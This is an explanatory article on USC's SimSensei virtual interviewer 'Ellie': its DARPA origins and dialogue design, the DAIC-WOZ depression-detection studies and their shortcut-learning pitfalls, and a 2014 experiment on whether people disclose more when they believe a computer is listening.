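# SimSensei and Ellie: the USC virtual interviewer and the studies of self-disclosure

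## The DARPA project and how Ellie conducts an interview

SimSensei is a computer system that interviews people about their lives and moods and looks for signs of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Researchers at the Institute for Creative Technologies, a University of Southern California laboratory affiliated with the US Army, built it in the early 2010s. The participant sits in front of a screen and talks with Ellie, a virtual human, or animated character, who asks questions and responds with speech, gestures and facial expressions. Meanwhile, a second program, MultiSense, tracks the participant's face, head, gaze and voice. The team hoped to extract distress indicators from this data and pass them to a clinician. These indicators are measurable features of speech or behaviour that correlate with depression, anxiety or PTSD.

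### What DARPA wanted

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for Ellie through its Detection and Computational Analysis of Psychological Signals (DCAPS) programme. According to DARPA's programme summary, *Detection and Computational Analysis of Psychological Signals*, between 12 and 25 percent of the personnel who had returned from Iraq and Afghanistan by 2008 may have had PTSD, and only a small fraction of warfighters with psychological problems looked for help. DCAPS researchers were to search everyday behaviour for "honest signals", the cues people give off without intending to. *DARPA Program Aims to Help Counselors Spot Signs of Stress, PTSD*, an article from the military electronics association AFCEA, describes two other parts of the programme: a smartphone app that followed users' daily habits and stored their spoken diaries,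 and a baseball cap that recorded electrical activity from the scalp.

Service members have reasons to keep symptoms to themselves. After a deployment they fill in the Post-Deployment Health Assessment (PDHA), a military questionnaire, and their answers enter their health records. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, cite the stigma of mental illness and the fear that a positive screen will later rule out certain jobs or a security clearance. RAND's *SimCoach Evaluation* lists the same worries among the barriers to treatment. Soldiers returning to Fort Stewart, Georgia, were two to four times as likely to report mental health problems when they answered anonymously, according to Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*.

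An anonymous form removes some of that fear, but people don't feel much connection to a form. Psychologists use the word rapport for the connection and ease two people feel in a conversation. Morency, Stratou and colleagues (2015), in *SimSensei Demonstration*, describe it as "harmony, fluidity, synchrony, and flow". Interviewers build rapport with attentive eye contact, nods, an open posture and follow-up questions, and people who feel it tend to disclose more. But a human interviewer might also judge them. According to Lucas and colleagues, the idea behind Ellie was that a virtual human could offer both rapport and anonymity.

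Louis-Philippe Morency, a computer scientist who works on the automatic reading of faces and voices, led SimSensei with Albert "Skip" Rizzo, a psychologist who directs medical virtual reality work at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT). Jonathan Gratch and Gale Lucas studied rapport and self-disclosure, which means revealing personal information, especially information that could bring shame or harm. David DeVault, Fabrizio Morbini and others worked on the dialogue software. The institute's partner was Cogito, an MIT spin-off that analyses speech. In the press release that introduced the project, *ICT Developing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Tools for Mental Health* (2012), Rizzo argued that computers could offer "anonymity and access" to people who suffer in silence.

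None of these people proposed that Ellie should diagnose anyone. DARPA wanted "a general metric of psychological health", and the programme manager, Daniel Ragsdale, told AFCEA that the system would only provide indicators of possible distress. According to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, Morency compared the system to a nurse who takes a patient's vital signs before the doctor comes in. The comparison holds only if the indicators are accurate enough to be worth a doctor's attention, and only the recorded interviews could show whether they were.

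### From human interviewers to an automated Ellie

*SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built a working system in two years, with 351 participants and three development cycles.

In the first cycle, human interviewers held 120 face-to-face conversations with paid participants, starting with small talk and moving on to symptoms such as poor sleep and then to traumatic events. The team searched the recordings for participant behaviours that might indicate distress. It asked clinicians which behaviours they would rely on, then favoured those that software could plausibly measure. A clinician may notice how well groomed a patient is, for example, but in 2014 that was very hard to quantify automatically. The team also studied the interviewers as a model for Ellie. Besides asking questions, good interviewers murmured agreement, showed surprise or sympathy,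 and asked for more at the right moment. They also digressed, sometimes discussing at length why a family had moved from one town to another, which would be difficult to automate.

The project then ran 140 Wizard-of-Oz sessions, in which hidden human operators chose what the virtual human said and did. One operator picked Ellie's words from a list of 191 utterances while another picked from 23 nonverbal behaviours, because a single person could not keep up with both. The list held 87 interview questions, 26 prompts to continue, 24 neutral backchannels (small sounds such as "uh huh" that show someone is listening), 25 expressions of empathy, five of surprise and 24 miscellaneous utterances. The project kept the list short on purpose, because if two people could sustain a good interview with a fixed set of options, software might learn from their recorded choices how to select from the same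 set. The participants in these 140 sessions believed that Ellie was automated. In other sessions, the project told people that a human was controlling her, and the effect of that belief became the subject of a separate experiment.

In the third cycle, the software ran all 91 sessions without operators, and each interview lasted 15 to 25 minutes. The team cut Ellie's repertoire to about 100 utterances, 60 of which were main questions. They removed her expressions of surprise because they found that knowing when to say "wow!" often takes a deep understanding of what someone has just said.

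*A Demonstration of Dialogue Processing in SimSensei Kiosk* (Morbini, DeVault and colleagues, 2014) divides the interview into three phases. In the opening phase, Ellie builds rapport with easy questions, such as what the participant likes about Los Angeles. In the diagnostic phase, she asks about changes in behaviour or thoughts, sleep and similar matters. In the closing phase, she turns to pleasant subjects, such as how the participant's best friend would describe them, so that people leave in a better mood. The order of the questions hardly varies, but some answers lead to follow-up questions. In the version that USC Viterbi describes, participants who answer "yes" to "Are you a veteran?" are asked more about that subject.

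### One exchange, step by step

When a participant answers one of Ellie's questions, a speech recogniser called PocketSphinx turns the speech into text. The microphone is always open, so nobody has to press a button to talk. Recognition is harder here than in a flight-booking system, for example, because someone asked "what's one of your most memorable experiences?" may talk about anything. The recogniser gets many words wrong, and every later step has to work despite those errors.

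The software must also detect when an answer is over. It waits for a silence longer than a set threshold. People often pause to think about personal questions, so the team tuned the threshold on the earlier interviews to keep interruptions rare. Ellie still sometimes starts too soon. In one published dialogue she talks over a participant, says "I'm sorry please continue" and stops. The system then lengthens its threshold to allow for people who pause longer than most.

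Four classifiers work on the recognised text. The first labels the kind of utterance (a statement, a yes, a no, a question), using patterns from a standard collection of labelled conversations. The second spots expected phrases in small talk, such as the name of a city when Ellie has asked where someone is from. The third handles answers to particular questions. After "how close are you to your family?", for example, it looks for different ways of saying "close". The fourth scores the valence of the words as positive, negative or neutral, and Ellie's sympathetic responses depend on this score.

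Valence scoring starts from SentiWordNet, a dictionary of about 117,000 entries that gives positive and negative scores to the different senses of words. A word can have several entries, so the system averages over them. For a word *w* with a set of entries *E(w)*, the score is

$$v(w) = \frac{\sum_{e \in E(w)} \left(\mathrm{PosScore}_e(w) - \mathrm{NegScore}_e(w)\right)}{|E(w)|}$$

The system scores a word by subtracting the negative score of each of its entries from the positive score, then averaging the results. For example, a hypothetical word with one entry at 0.5 positive and another at 0.25 negative would score (0.5 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. The system then averages the scores of all the words in the utterance, regardless of their order. An utterance is positive if this mean is above an upper threshold, negative if it is below a lower threshold, and neutral if it is in between. Utterances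 that have fewer than three words or contain an explicit negation count as neutral whatever their score, because the method often got them wrong.

Ellie then chooses what to say next by following hand-written rules for each main question, based on the classifiers' output and the number of seconds the participant spoke. DeVault and colleagues give an example in which Ellie asks how the participant has been feeling lately, and the participant replies, "Not good at all". The rule on negation classes this answer as neutral, although a human listener would probably respond to the bad news. Because the answer lasted less than four seconds, Ellie says, "Can you tell me about that?" The participant then talks at length about recently leaving prison, getting older, and wishing he or she had made better decisions. This answer is classed as negative, so Ellie says, "I'm sorry".

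The software produced this exchange using a timer and a word list, though it reads like tactful listening and may have felt that way to the participant. DeVault and colleagues acknowledge that the rules had to make Ellie seem interested and sympathetic even though the system's understanding of what people told her was "relatively shallow and limited".

MultiSense runs throughout the interview. *Clinical interviewing by a virtual human agent with automatic behavior analysis* (Rizzo, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) lists its off-the-shelf hardware as webcams, a microphone and a Microsoft Kinect, the motion sensor sold for video games. The software combines several existing trackers for the head, face, gaze and voice to produce signals such as smile intensity, head position and the share of time the participant spends talking. *A Demonstration of the Perception System in SimSensei* (Stratou, Morency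 and colleagues) explains that each signal can serve two purposes. The measurement of a weak smile may go into the analysis of distress indicators, which provides summary statistics when the interview ends. It also goes straight to the software that animates Ellie, which can make her smile back. In the published rules, Ellie's follow-up remarks depend on words and speaking time, although press accounts can give the impression that she reads a sad face and changes her line of questioning. The MultiSense signals help with the timing of turns and with how she looks while she listens.

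Every line Ellie speaks is a pre-recorded audio clip, so the team could prepare her speaking gestures in advance. An animator studied videos of a clinician in role play with an actor, and a program called Cerebella matched gestures to the meaning of each line. Her reactions while listening had to be produced live. The human operators had been able to give Ellie nods, smiles and looks of concern or surprise, but the automated version kept only the nods and smiles because the designers considered it "less risky not to express feedback than to express an inappropriate one". A participant is unlikely to notice a missing nod, but a smile during a story about a dead friend could end their willingness to talk. For the same reason, the system labels short or negated answers neutral by default, since a wrong label could make Ellie say "that's great" to someone in distress.

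### What participants thought of her

After each session, participants filled in a rapport questionnaire. Those who had talked with Ellie also rated her on nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and completed a standard usability scale. The table gives the main results from DeVault and colleagues, with percentages showing the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Measure | Face to face | Wizard-of-Oz | Automated |
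|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to share information | – | 84.2% | 87.9% |
| Comfortable sharing | – | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| Shared a lot of personal information | – | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| Ellie was sensitive to my body language | – | 40.3% | 27.5% |
| Would recommend Ellie to a friend | – | 69.8% | 56.1% |
| Ellie was a good listener (mean, 1–5) | – | 4.10 | 3.56 |
| Usability (mean score) | – | 74.37 | 68.68 |
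| Rapport (mean score) | 74.42 | 80.71 | 75.43 |

Of the nine statements, only "good listener" showed a statistically significant gap between the operators and the software. One would expect a gap there, because the team had to cut so much of the listening. Usability and rapport also fell significantly when the software took over. But the designers cared most about willingness to share, and people said they were about as willing to share with the automated Ellie as with the human-operated one.

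The automated Ellie scored about as well on rapport as human interviewers in the same room, and the Wizard-of-Oz Ellie scored higher than they did, even though the same interviewers were operating her. DeVault and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable revealing sensitive things to a computer, but say this needs further study. The three groups took part in successive studies without random assignment, so some of the gap in rapport could reflect who answered the Craigslist advertisements and flyers. The face-to-face group was 72 percent men with an average age of about 46, while the Wizard-of-Oz group was 54 percent men with an average age of about 39. The lack of a significant difference between the automated Ellie and the human interviewers also does not prove that they are equally good at building rapport.

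All of these numbers also record participants' impressions of a single session. Agreeing with "I was willing to share information with Ellie" does not show that a participant shared any, and the paper calls for more objective measures.

### Ellie beside the systems of 2026

Language models have since removed the limitation that shaped almost every design choice above. *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans* (Bathurst, 2026) traces the institute's work from SimCoach, a 2009 virtual guide to mental health care, through SimSensei to Sidekick, a conversational system that Rizzo co-developed. The Department of Veterans Affairs recently approved Sidekick, which answers veterans' questions about healthcare, housing and benefits using material that the department's specialists selected. *Battle Buddy*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, describes a suicide-prevention app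 that features a virtual human and is now in user testing. Both systems are meant more to guide and support people than to measure distress.

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) returned to the interview in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They trained a Google model on simulated patients, then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in text conversations with it. A separate panel of psychiatrists preferred it to the untrained version in 76.7 percent of matched pairs. The model can follow up on what a patient means, and it proposes diagnoses, which Ellie never did. But it left out at least one critical question in 60.6 percent of simulated intakes. Ellie's mostly fixed list was stiff, but it gave clinicians nearly the same questions in the same recorded voice every time, which DeVault and colleagues considered an advantage over human interviewers.

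Some of the new systems still show an embodied agent on the screen. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Diebold and colleagues, 2026) describes one for psychotherapy that uses a language model to analyse a client's statements during the conversation. Researchers in Texas are developing what may be the system most similar to Ellie's original design, a virtual interviewer that asks screening questions while it observes facial expressions. It looks for apathy, an early indicator of dementia, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Digital human could allow for better early dementia detection* (2026).

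## Can depression and PTSD be detected from the interviews?

The SimSensei team recorded its interviews so researchers could compare people who reported symptoms of depression or PTSD with people who did not. On average, the two groups differ in how they speak, smile and move. It is much harder to tell whether one person is depressed, and some of the best-known scores on these recordings probably depend a good deal on the questions Ellie asked.

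### The recordings and their labels

The collection is called the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC). *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes four types of interview: face-to-face with a human, by video link with a human (teleconference), with an agent controlled by humans (Wizard-of-Oz), and with an autonomous agent (automated). The team recorded sound and video, kept the participants' questionnaire answers, and transcribed part of the material. Some participants also wore physiological sensors.

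The team recruited participants through Craigslist, with one advertisement for people previously diagnosed with depression, PTSD or traumatic brain injury and another for anyone aged 18 to 65. It also recruited veterans at a US Vets site in California. Symptoms are therefore more common in the corpus than one would expect in the general public.

The labels come from questionnaires that participants filled in before the interview. The team used the PTSD Checklist (PCL) for PTSD and the PHQ-8 for depression. The PHQ-8 is the standard PHQ-9 form without the question about suicidal thoughts, and it asks how often a person has had symptoms such as poor sleep or low mood in the past two weeks. Each of the eight answers scores 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 24, and the usual cut-off for depression is 10.

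A PHQ-8 label can differ from a person's medical history. In *Self-reported symptoms of depression and PTSD are associated with reduced vowel space* (2015), Scherer, Lucas and colleagues studied 253 people who talked with the automated Ellie. Of these, 54 percent said they had been diagnosed with depression at some point, but only 18.6 percent scored positive on the day. Severity scores for depression and PTSD were also correlated at 0.81, so software trained to detect one condition will mostly pick up the other as well.

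Most outside researchers use one of two public releases. DAIC-WOZ has 189 Wizard-of-Oz interviews: 107 for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. E-DAIC, an extended release that adds automated interviews, has 163 interviews for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. Researchers fit a model to the training interviews and compare versions of it on the development interviews. They should use the test interviews only at the end.

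### Faces, voices and words

The team's early papers often give their results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Even when *g* is 1, the scores of many people in the two groups overlap.

In *Automatic Behavior Descriptors for Psychological Disorder Analysis* (2013), Scherer, Stratou and colleagues examined 111 face-to-face interviews. They combined participants' scores for depression, anxiety and PTSD into one measure of distress, then compared the most distressed third with the least distressed third. The distressed group smiled less intensely, averaging 12.3 against 23.8 on a scale of 0 to 100 (*g* = −0.75), and looked down more (*g* = −0.64). In student annotations of the videos, the distressed group also rubbed or fidgeted with their hands for longer at a time, 4.0 seconds against 2.5 (*g* = 0.93).

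The differences shrank when the researchers looked at depression alone. Smile intensity still differed significantly (*g* = −0.45), but gaze and smile duration did not. If smile intensity were normally distributed, a *g* of that size would mean that a randomly chosen depressed person smiled less intensely than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

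The comparison of thirds also leaves out the people in the middle, who are the hardest to classify and whom a real screening programme would have to assess. The interviewers also based some of their questions on participants' questionnaire answers. Participants who had reported trauma may therefore have been asked more about it, and people smile less when they talk about trauma.

Ellie's interviews were more standardised. In *Investigating Voice Quality as a Speaker-Independent Indicator of Depression and PTSD* (2013), Scherer, Stratou and colleagues compared 18 people who scored above 10 on the depression questionnaire with 18 who scored below 8, all from Wizard-of-Oz sessions. They estimated the pulses of air that pass through the vocal folds and measured how tense or breathy each voice was. The depressed group had tenser voices, with an effect size of *g* = −1.06 on the clearest of the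 four measures.

A classifier using only those four measures classified 75 percent of the 36 people correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For each person, the researchers trained it only on everyone else's speech, so it could not rely on recognising a voice. It did better on answers to positive questions (69 percent) than on answers to negative ones (58 percent). The researchers suggest that people without symptoms brighten up at cheerful questions, while distressed people stay much the same. Medication could also change a voice, but the ethics rules did not let the team collect medication records.

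In the larger study of 253 automated interviews, Scherer, Lucas and colleagues measured vowel space, the range of sound frequencies a speaker covers in vowels like those in "heed", "hod" and "who'd". People who reported symptoms of depression or PTSD had a significantly smaller vowel space. One possible reason is that depression can slow the movements of the tongue and jaw.

Depression may slow other movements too. In *Audiovisual Behavior Descriptors for Depression Assessment*, Scherer, Stratou and Morency looked for slowed movement and reduced emotional expression in interviews with Ellie. DeVault and colleagues' overview of the Wizard-of-Oz sessions reports that people who scored positive for depression varied their head movements less and were less expressive, but it gives no effect sizes.

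*Verbal indicators of psychological distress in interactive dialogue with a virtual human* (DeVault, Georgila and colleagues, 2013) is the main source on word choice. The researchers analysed 43 Wizard-of-Oz interviews, 13 of them with people who scored as depressed. The depressed participants took longer to start answering (1.72 seconds on average, against 1.08) and said "um" and "uh" less often. The researchers also scored how positive or negative each word was, using the same dictionary as Ellie's software. Over whole interviews, these scores did not differ significantly between the groups. But when Ellie asked about the last time they felt really happy, the depressed participants' words were less positive, with an average peak score of 0.15 against 0.26, a difference of about one standard deviation. One participant with depression and PTSD talked about playing with a dog when "super bored",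 while a participant without symptoms described a beautiful sunny day, friends and good grades.

The researchers then tried to classify individuals. For PTSD, their software was right 74.4 percent of the time, well above the 53.5 percent it would have scored by giving everyone the more common label. For depression, it was right 72.1 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for the same baseline, a difference of one more correct answer among 43 people. DeVault, Georgila and colleagues say they tested many features on a small corpus, and they do not claim that the results for particular questions carry over to other data.

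Men and women may also need different indicators. Stratou, Scherer and colleagues found in *Automatic Nonverbal Behavior Indicators of Depression and PTSD* that gender plays an important role in assessing both conditions from behaviour. In the voice study, average pitch differed between depressed women and depressed men by about four standard deviations, a far larger gap than any measure showed between depressed and non-depressed people. If one sex is more common in the depressed group, software can therefore appear to detect depression when it is partly detecting sex. Other researchers reported in 2021 that a gender imbalance in DAIC-WOZ had inflated published scores.

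Morency's group continued to develop the sensing software. *MultiSense* (Stratou and Morency, 2017) describes a version that interprets behaviour in context, so it can treat a blank face after a cheerful question differently from one after a sad question. Stratou and Morency found that context helped them infer distress, which fits the earlier results on positive questions.

### The AVEC contests and the F1 score

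Outside groups worked on the problem through the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), an annual contest in which teams test their software on the same data. *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) describes a task based on DAIC-WOZ in which teams had to predict whether each participant's PHQ-8 score indicated depression. The organisers ranked the teams by F1 score.

The F1 score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are depressed, and recall is the share of depressed people whom the software flags:

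$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here *TP* is the number of depressed people flagged, *FP* the number of non-depressed people flagged, and *FN* the number of depressed people missed. For example, the published test results for the organisers' video system imply that it flagged 15 people, 7 of them depressed, and missed 2 other depressed people. Its precision was 7/15, or 0.47, and its recall was 7/9, or 0.78, so its F1 was 0.58.

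Researchers usually calculate F1 for the non-depressed group as well and average the two scores, which gave this system about 0.72. All F1 scores below are averages of this kind. For comparison, if a third of the people in a set are depressed, software that labels everyone "not depressed" gets an average F1 of 0.40.

Valstar and colleagues also encouraged teams to predict each person's PHQ-8 score. The organisers' starting system, which combined audio and video, had a typical error of 6.62 points on the development set. This was worse than predicting the same average score for everyone in the training and development sets, which would have given an error of 5.73.

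### How Ellie's questions give away the answer

Over the next few years, scores on the DAIC-WOZ development set rose sharply. Some of the highest came from models that received both Ellie's and the participant's sides of the conversation. Two models that combined text with other signals reached 0.92 and 0.96. Their developers argued that Ellie's questions provided useful context for the answers.

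Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected another explanation and tested it by training two very different kinds of model on Ellie's words alone. One, Longformer, is a pretrained language model for long documents. The other is a graph model that links each word to the interviews in which it occurs and estimates how strongly that word indicates depression, so researchers can see which words drive its decisions.

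On the development set, the Longformer scored 0.72 using the participants' words and 0.84 using only Ellie's. The graph model scored 0.85 using the participants' words and 0.88 using only Ellie's.

The follow-up questions explain this result. Ellie might ask many participants, "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" If someone said yes, the hidden operator tended to continue with questions such as "How long ago were you diagnosed?" and "Do you still go to therapy now?" A reader could therefore infer the participant's answer from Ellie's lines alone. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examined, the graph model based its decision on four questions of this kind. Most such questions come in the second half of the interview. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's lines still scored 0.84, but one trained on the first half scored only 0.60.

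The researchers then deliberately exploited the flaw by labelling a person depressed only when the participant-only and interviewer-only graph models agreed. This method scored 0.90, the highest result from text alone on the dataset at the time.

A past diagnosis is relevant to whether someone is depressed now, but a single question on a form can collect the same information. A high score that depends on it is not evidence that software can detect depression from the way a person talks. Removing Ellie's lines may not completely solve the problem, because participants also mention therapists and diagnoses in their answers. The participant-only graph model did, however, use words from all parts of the interview.

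### Scores on new people

Burdisso and colleagues made all their measurements on the development set. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues repeated the comparison with the test set included. The table shows their average F1 scores on DAIC-WOZ.

| Model | Words used | Development (35 people) | Test (47 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model | Participant's | 0.85 | 0.59 |
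| Graph model | Interviewer's | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer | Interviewer's | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The graph model did strikingly worse on the test set than on the development set, whichever speaker's words it used. The researchers had tried several versions of each model and kept the one that did best on the development set. With only 35 people in that set, the winning version may have done best largely by luck, as the drop on the test set suggests. A published score of 0.85 or 0.90 on the development set is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do with new people.

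The comparison between speakers is less clear. On the test set, the graph model scored 0.03 higher with the interviewer's words than with the participant's, but one or two people could account for that gap. The Longformer scored 0.15 higher with the participant's words. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that captures meaning better may rely less on the shortcut. Their E-DAIC results make this doubtful, because the same kind of model scored 0.40 on that test set with the participants' words and 0.56 with the interviewer's. The interviewer-only Longformer also scored 0.84 in the 2024 paper and 0.73 in the 2026 paper on the same development set, so its scores seem to vary a good deal between training runs or set-ups.

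A test set of 47 people is too small to settle such questions. If a model's true accuracy were 70 percent, chance could easily produce a measured accuracy from about 57 to 83 percent. F1 is even less reliable, since half of it depends on the few people who are depressed. The results Valstar and colleagues published in 2016 imply that only nine people in the test set counted as depressed, so identifying one more of them would have raised recall by 11 percentage points. The labels may also have changed since then, because the 2016 results imply seven depressed people in the development set, while Burdisso and colleagues count 12.

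The shortcut also exists in interviews without hidden operators. The automated Ellie chose some follow-up questions based on participants' answers, and on the E-DAIC development set the graph model scored 0.74 from the interviewer's words and 0.70 from the participant's. Watawana and colleagues found a larger gap in ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 116 people. On those interviews, the Longformer averaged 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants' across five splits of the data.

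The Longformer's 0.68 is the most informative of these recent DAIC-WOZ results for detecting depression from what people say, because it comes from the test set and uses only participants' words. It is no better than the 0.72 of the 2016 video system, although the two may not have used the same labels. The Longformer is small by the standards of 2026, and a larger language model may well do better. But a larger model that receives the whole transcript can use the same follow-up questions, so interpreting its score also requires knowing which split it comes from and whose words the model used.

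### What a screening programme would face

Suppose a clinic uses a detector on 1,000 people, 10 percent of whom are depressed. Suppose also that the detector flags 70 percent of the depressed people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80 percent of the others (its specificity). These figures are assumptions for the example, not measurements of SimSensei.

Of the 100 depressed people, the detector flags 70 and misses 30. Of the 900 others, it wrongly flags 20 percent, or 180 people. The clinic then has 250 people to follow up, and only 70 of them, or 28 percent, are depressed. This is better than picking people at random, which would give 10 percent.

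The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common depression is. In the DAIC-WOZ training and development sets, about 30 percent of participants count as depressed. If 30 percent of the 1,000 people were depressed, the same detector would produce 210 true alarms and 140 false ones, so 60 percent of its alarms would be correct. Because people with past diagnoses were deliberately recruited for the corpus, precision measured on it will be higher than in an ordinary clinic.

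False alarms might be acceptable if a clinician spoke to everyone the system flagged and nothing went on their record. They would do more harm in the military, where people already worry that a positive screen could affect their careers. The 30 missed cases matter too, because a negative result could discourage someone from looking for help.

### The trouble with self-reported labels

Even a detector with a perfect score on DAIC would only have reproduced the questionnaire results, which are sometimes wrong. The PTSD Checklist has a reported sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 83 percent when measured against formal diagnoses.

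Concealment is a more serious problem for SimSensei, because DARPA wanted to find people who do not admit to their symptoms. For example, a soldier who has nightmares every night but denies them on the form enters the training data as someone without PTSD, and the software learns to treat that soldier's voice and face as signs of good health. If the software correctly flags a similar person in the test set, the wrong label makes the result count as a false alarm.

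Paid volunteers in a research study have less reason to hide symptoms than soldiers whose answers enter their health records, so concealment may be fairly rare in DAIC. If so, the labels are more trustworthy, but the corpus contains few examples of the people DARPA most wanted to reach. To show that software can find people whom a questionnaire misses, researchers would need clinicians to assess the same people independently.

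## The 2014 experiment on believing that no one is watching

SimSensei also needed people to be candid with Ellie, because a detector trained on people's own answers can only learn from what they are willing to admit. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether people are more candid when they believe no human is watching. People who thought Ellie was automated reported less fear of being judged than people who thought someone in another room was operating her. The effect was modest, and the experiment did not compare Ellie with a human interviewer, although many later accounts say it did.

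### Why people might admit more to a computer

The idea is much older than Ellie. In a 1996 meta-analysis of many earlier studies, Weisband and Kiesler found that people revealed more about themselves on computer-administered forms than with traditional methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. They suggested that a computer gives people "an illusion of privacy". *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018) cites similar results from interviews about health risks, in which people reported more binge drug use, prostitution and unprotected sex to a text-based program than to a person face to face.

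Gratch and colleagues distinguish three differences between a form and a human interviewer that could affect honesty. One is the mere presence of another person. In an earlier experiment, people disclosed more when they communicated by computer from separate rooms than when they met face to face.

Another is the belief that someone is judging the answers as they come. Survey researchers can remove this belief while the interviewer stays in the room. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will read the sheet eventually.

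The last of the three is rapport, which encourages disclosure. A form removes the person, the judgement and the rapport all at once, so comparing forms with interviews cannot show which of them matters. With Ellie, the researchers could keep the room empty, use the same friendly character every time, and change only what people believed about her.

### Two descriptions of Ellie

The team recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and randomly gave each one of two descriptions of Ellie. In the computer frame, the experimenter said that Ellie used artificial intelligence to converse and chose her responses with "a complex series of equations". In the human frame, the experimenter compared Ellie to a puppet and said that a colleague in another room would see and hear the participant and pick Ellie's lines from a pre-recorded set. The experimenter told both groups that the system preserved their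 anonymity and that nobody else would be in the room.

Participants were often misinformed about whether a person or a program was controlling Ellie. Two hidden operators chose her behaviour in some sessions and software did in others, regardless of what the participant had been told, and the operators were not supposed to know what that was. This let the researchers separate the effect of what participants believed from the effect of who or what was actually controlling Ellie.

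After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured fear of negative evaluation, the worry that the interviewer thought badly of them, with statements about being afraid that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, the slanting of answers to be seen favourably, indirectly through flattering statements that few people could honestly endorse in full. The table shows the average scores.

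| Measure | Computer frame | Human frame | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | .03 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | .05 |
| Self-deception | 66.72 | 68.59 | above .10 |
| Usability of the system | 72.46 | 68.54 | .075 |

Whether hidden operators or software actually controlled Ellie made no significant difference to participants' fear (17.19 with operators, 17.95 with software) or impression management (57.68 and 58.38). Participants found the automated Ellie harder to use, but her mistakes did not seem to make them more guarded.

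Some participants volunteered remarks that fit these results. One person in the human frame complained about the people listening in and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Another, in the computer frame, called the interview "way better than talking to a person".

The journal version of the study added two measures. According to Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs*, participants in the computer frame displayed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, explains that the sadness result came from an analysis of facial expressions on video. Facial expressions are harder to slant than questionnaire answers, so these results make it less likely that people in the computer frame simply filled in the forms differently, though a person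 can look sad without disclosing anything.

### How strong the evidence is

The conference paper gives the effect on fear as *d* = 0.75 (like Hedges' *g*, *d* is in standard deviations). That looks like a mistake. The paper also gives the test statistic, *F*(1, 130) = 4.90, and for two groups of about equal size one can convert *F* to *d* directly:

$$d \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{F}{df}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{4.90}{130}} \approx 0.39$$

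Here *df* is the second number in the brackets after *F*, which depends on how many people the analysis included. The same formula gives 0.30 and 0.52 for the paper's two effects on usability, matching the printed values, so the error is probably in the 0.75. If the scores were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.39 would mean that a randomly chosen person from the human frame was more afraid than a randomly chosen person from the computer frame about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for a *d* of 0.75.

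The result for impression management is weaker still. Its test statistic, *F*(1, 141) = 3.88, implies a *d* of about 0.33 and a p-value of about .051, just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

The number of people the researchers excluded is a bigger worry. They excluded 21 sessions because the operators had found out which description the participant had heard. They also excluded everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked afterwards whether a computer or a human had controlled Ellie. Only 154 of the 239 recruits remained, so at least 64 people must have failed this check. The system broke down in nine more sessions, which left 145 people, and 11 of those did not complete the fear questionnaire. The result for fear comes from the remaining 134 people, or 56 percent of those recruited.

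Dropping people who did not believe the description makes sense if the aim is to study belief, but participants were asked whether they believed it after the interview, so the interview could have influenced their answer. Someone in the human frame might have felt completely at ease with Ellie and concluded that nobody could really be watching. The researchers would have excluded this person, and the people left in the human frame would have been more anxious on average. This could produce a difference in fear even if the description had no effect. Comparing everyone according to the description they originally heard would avoid the problem, but Gratch and colleagues do not report that comparison.

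The two descriptions also differed in more than one respect, because the human frame included both an operator and an observer who could see and hear the participant. People may have minded the observer and not cared who chose Ellie's lines. If so, an automated interviewer would lose its advantage as soon as people learned that a clinician was watching a live feed. A third group, told that Ellie was automated but that someone was watching, would have helped to show which difference mattered.

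Finally, the conference version did not measure what people disclosed. Nobody counted symptoms or checked answers against medical records. Even the impression management score came from a form people completed after talking with Ellie, so it is only indirect evidence of how honest they were during the conversation. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they measured people's inclination to disclose and that objective measures would be useful.

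### A comparison the experiment did not make

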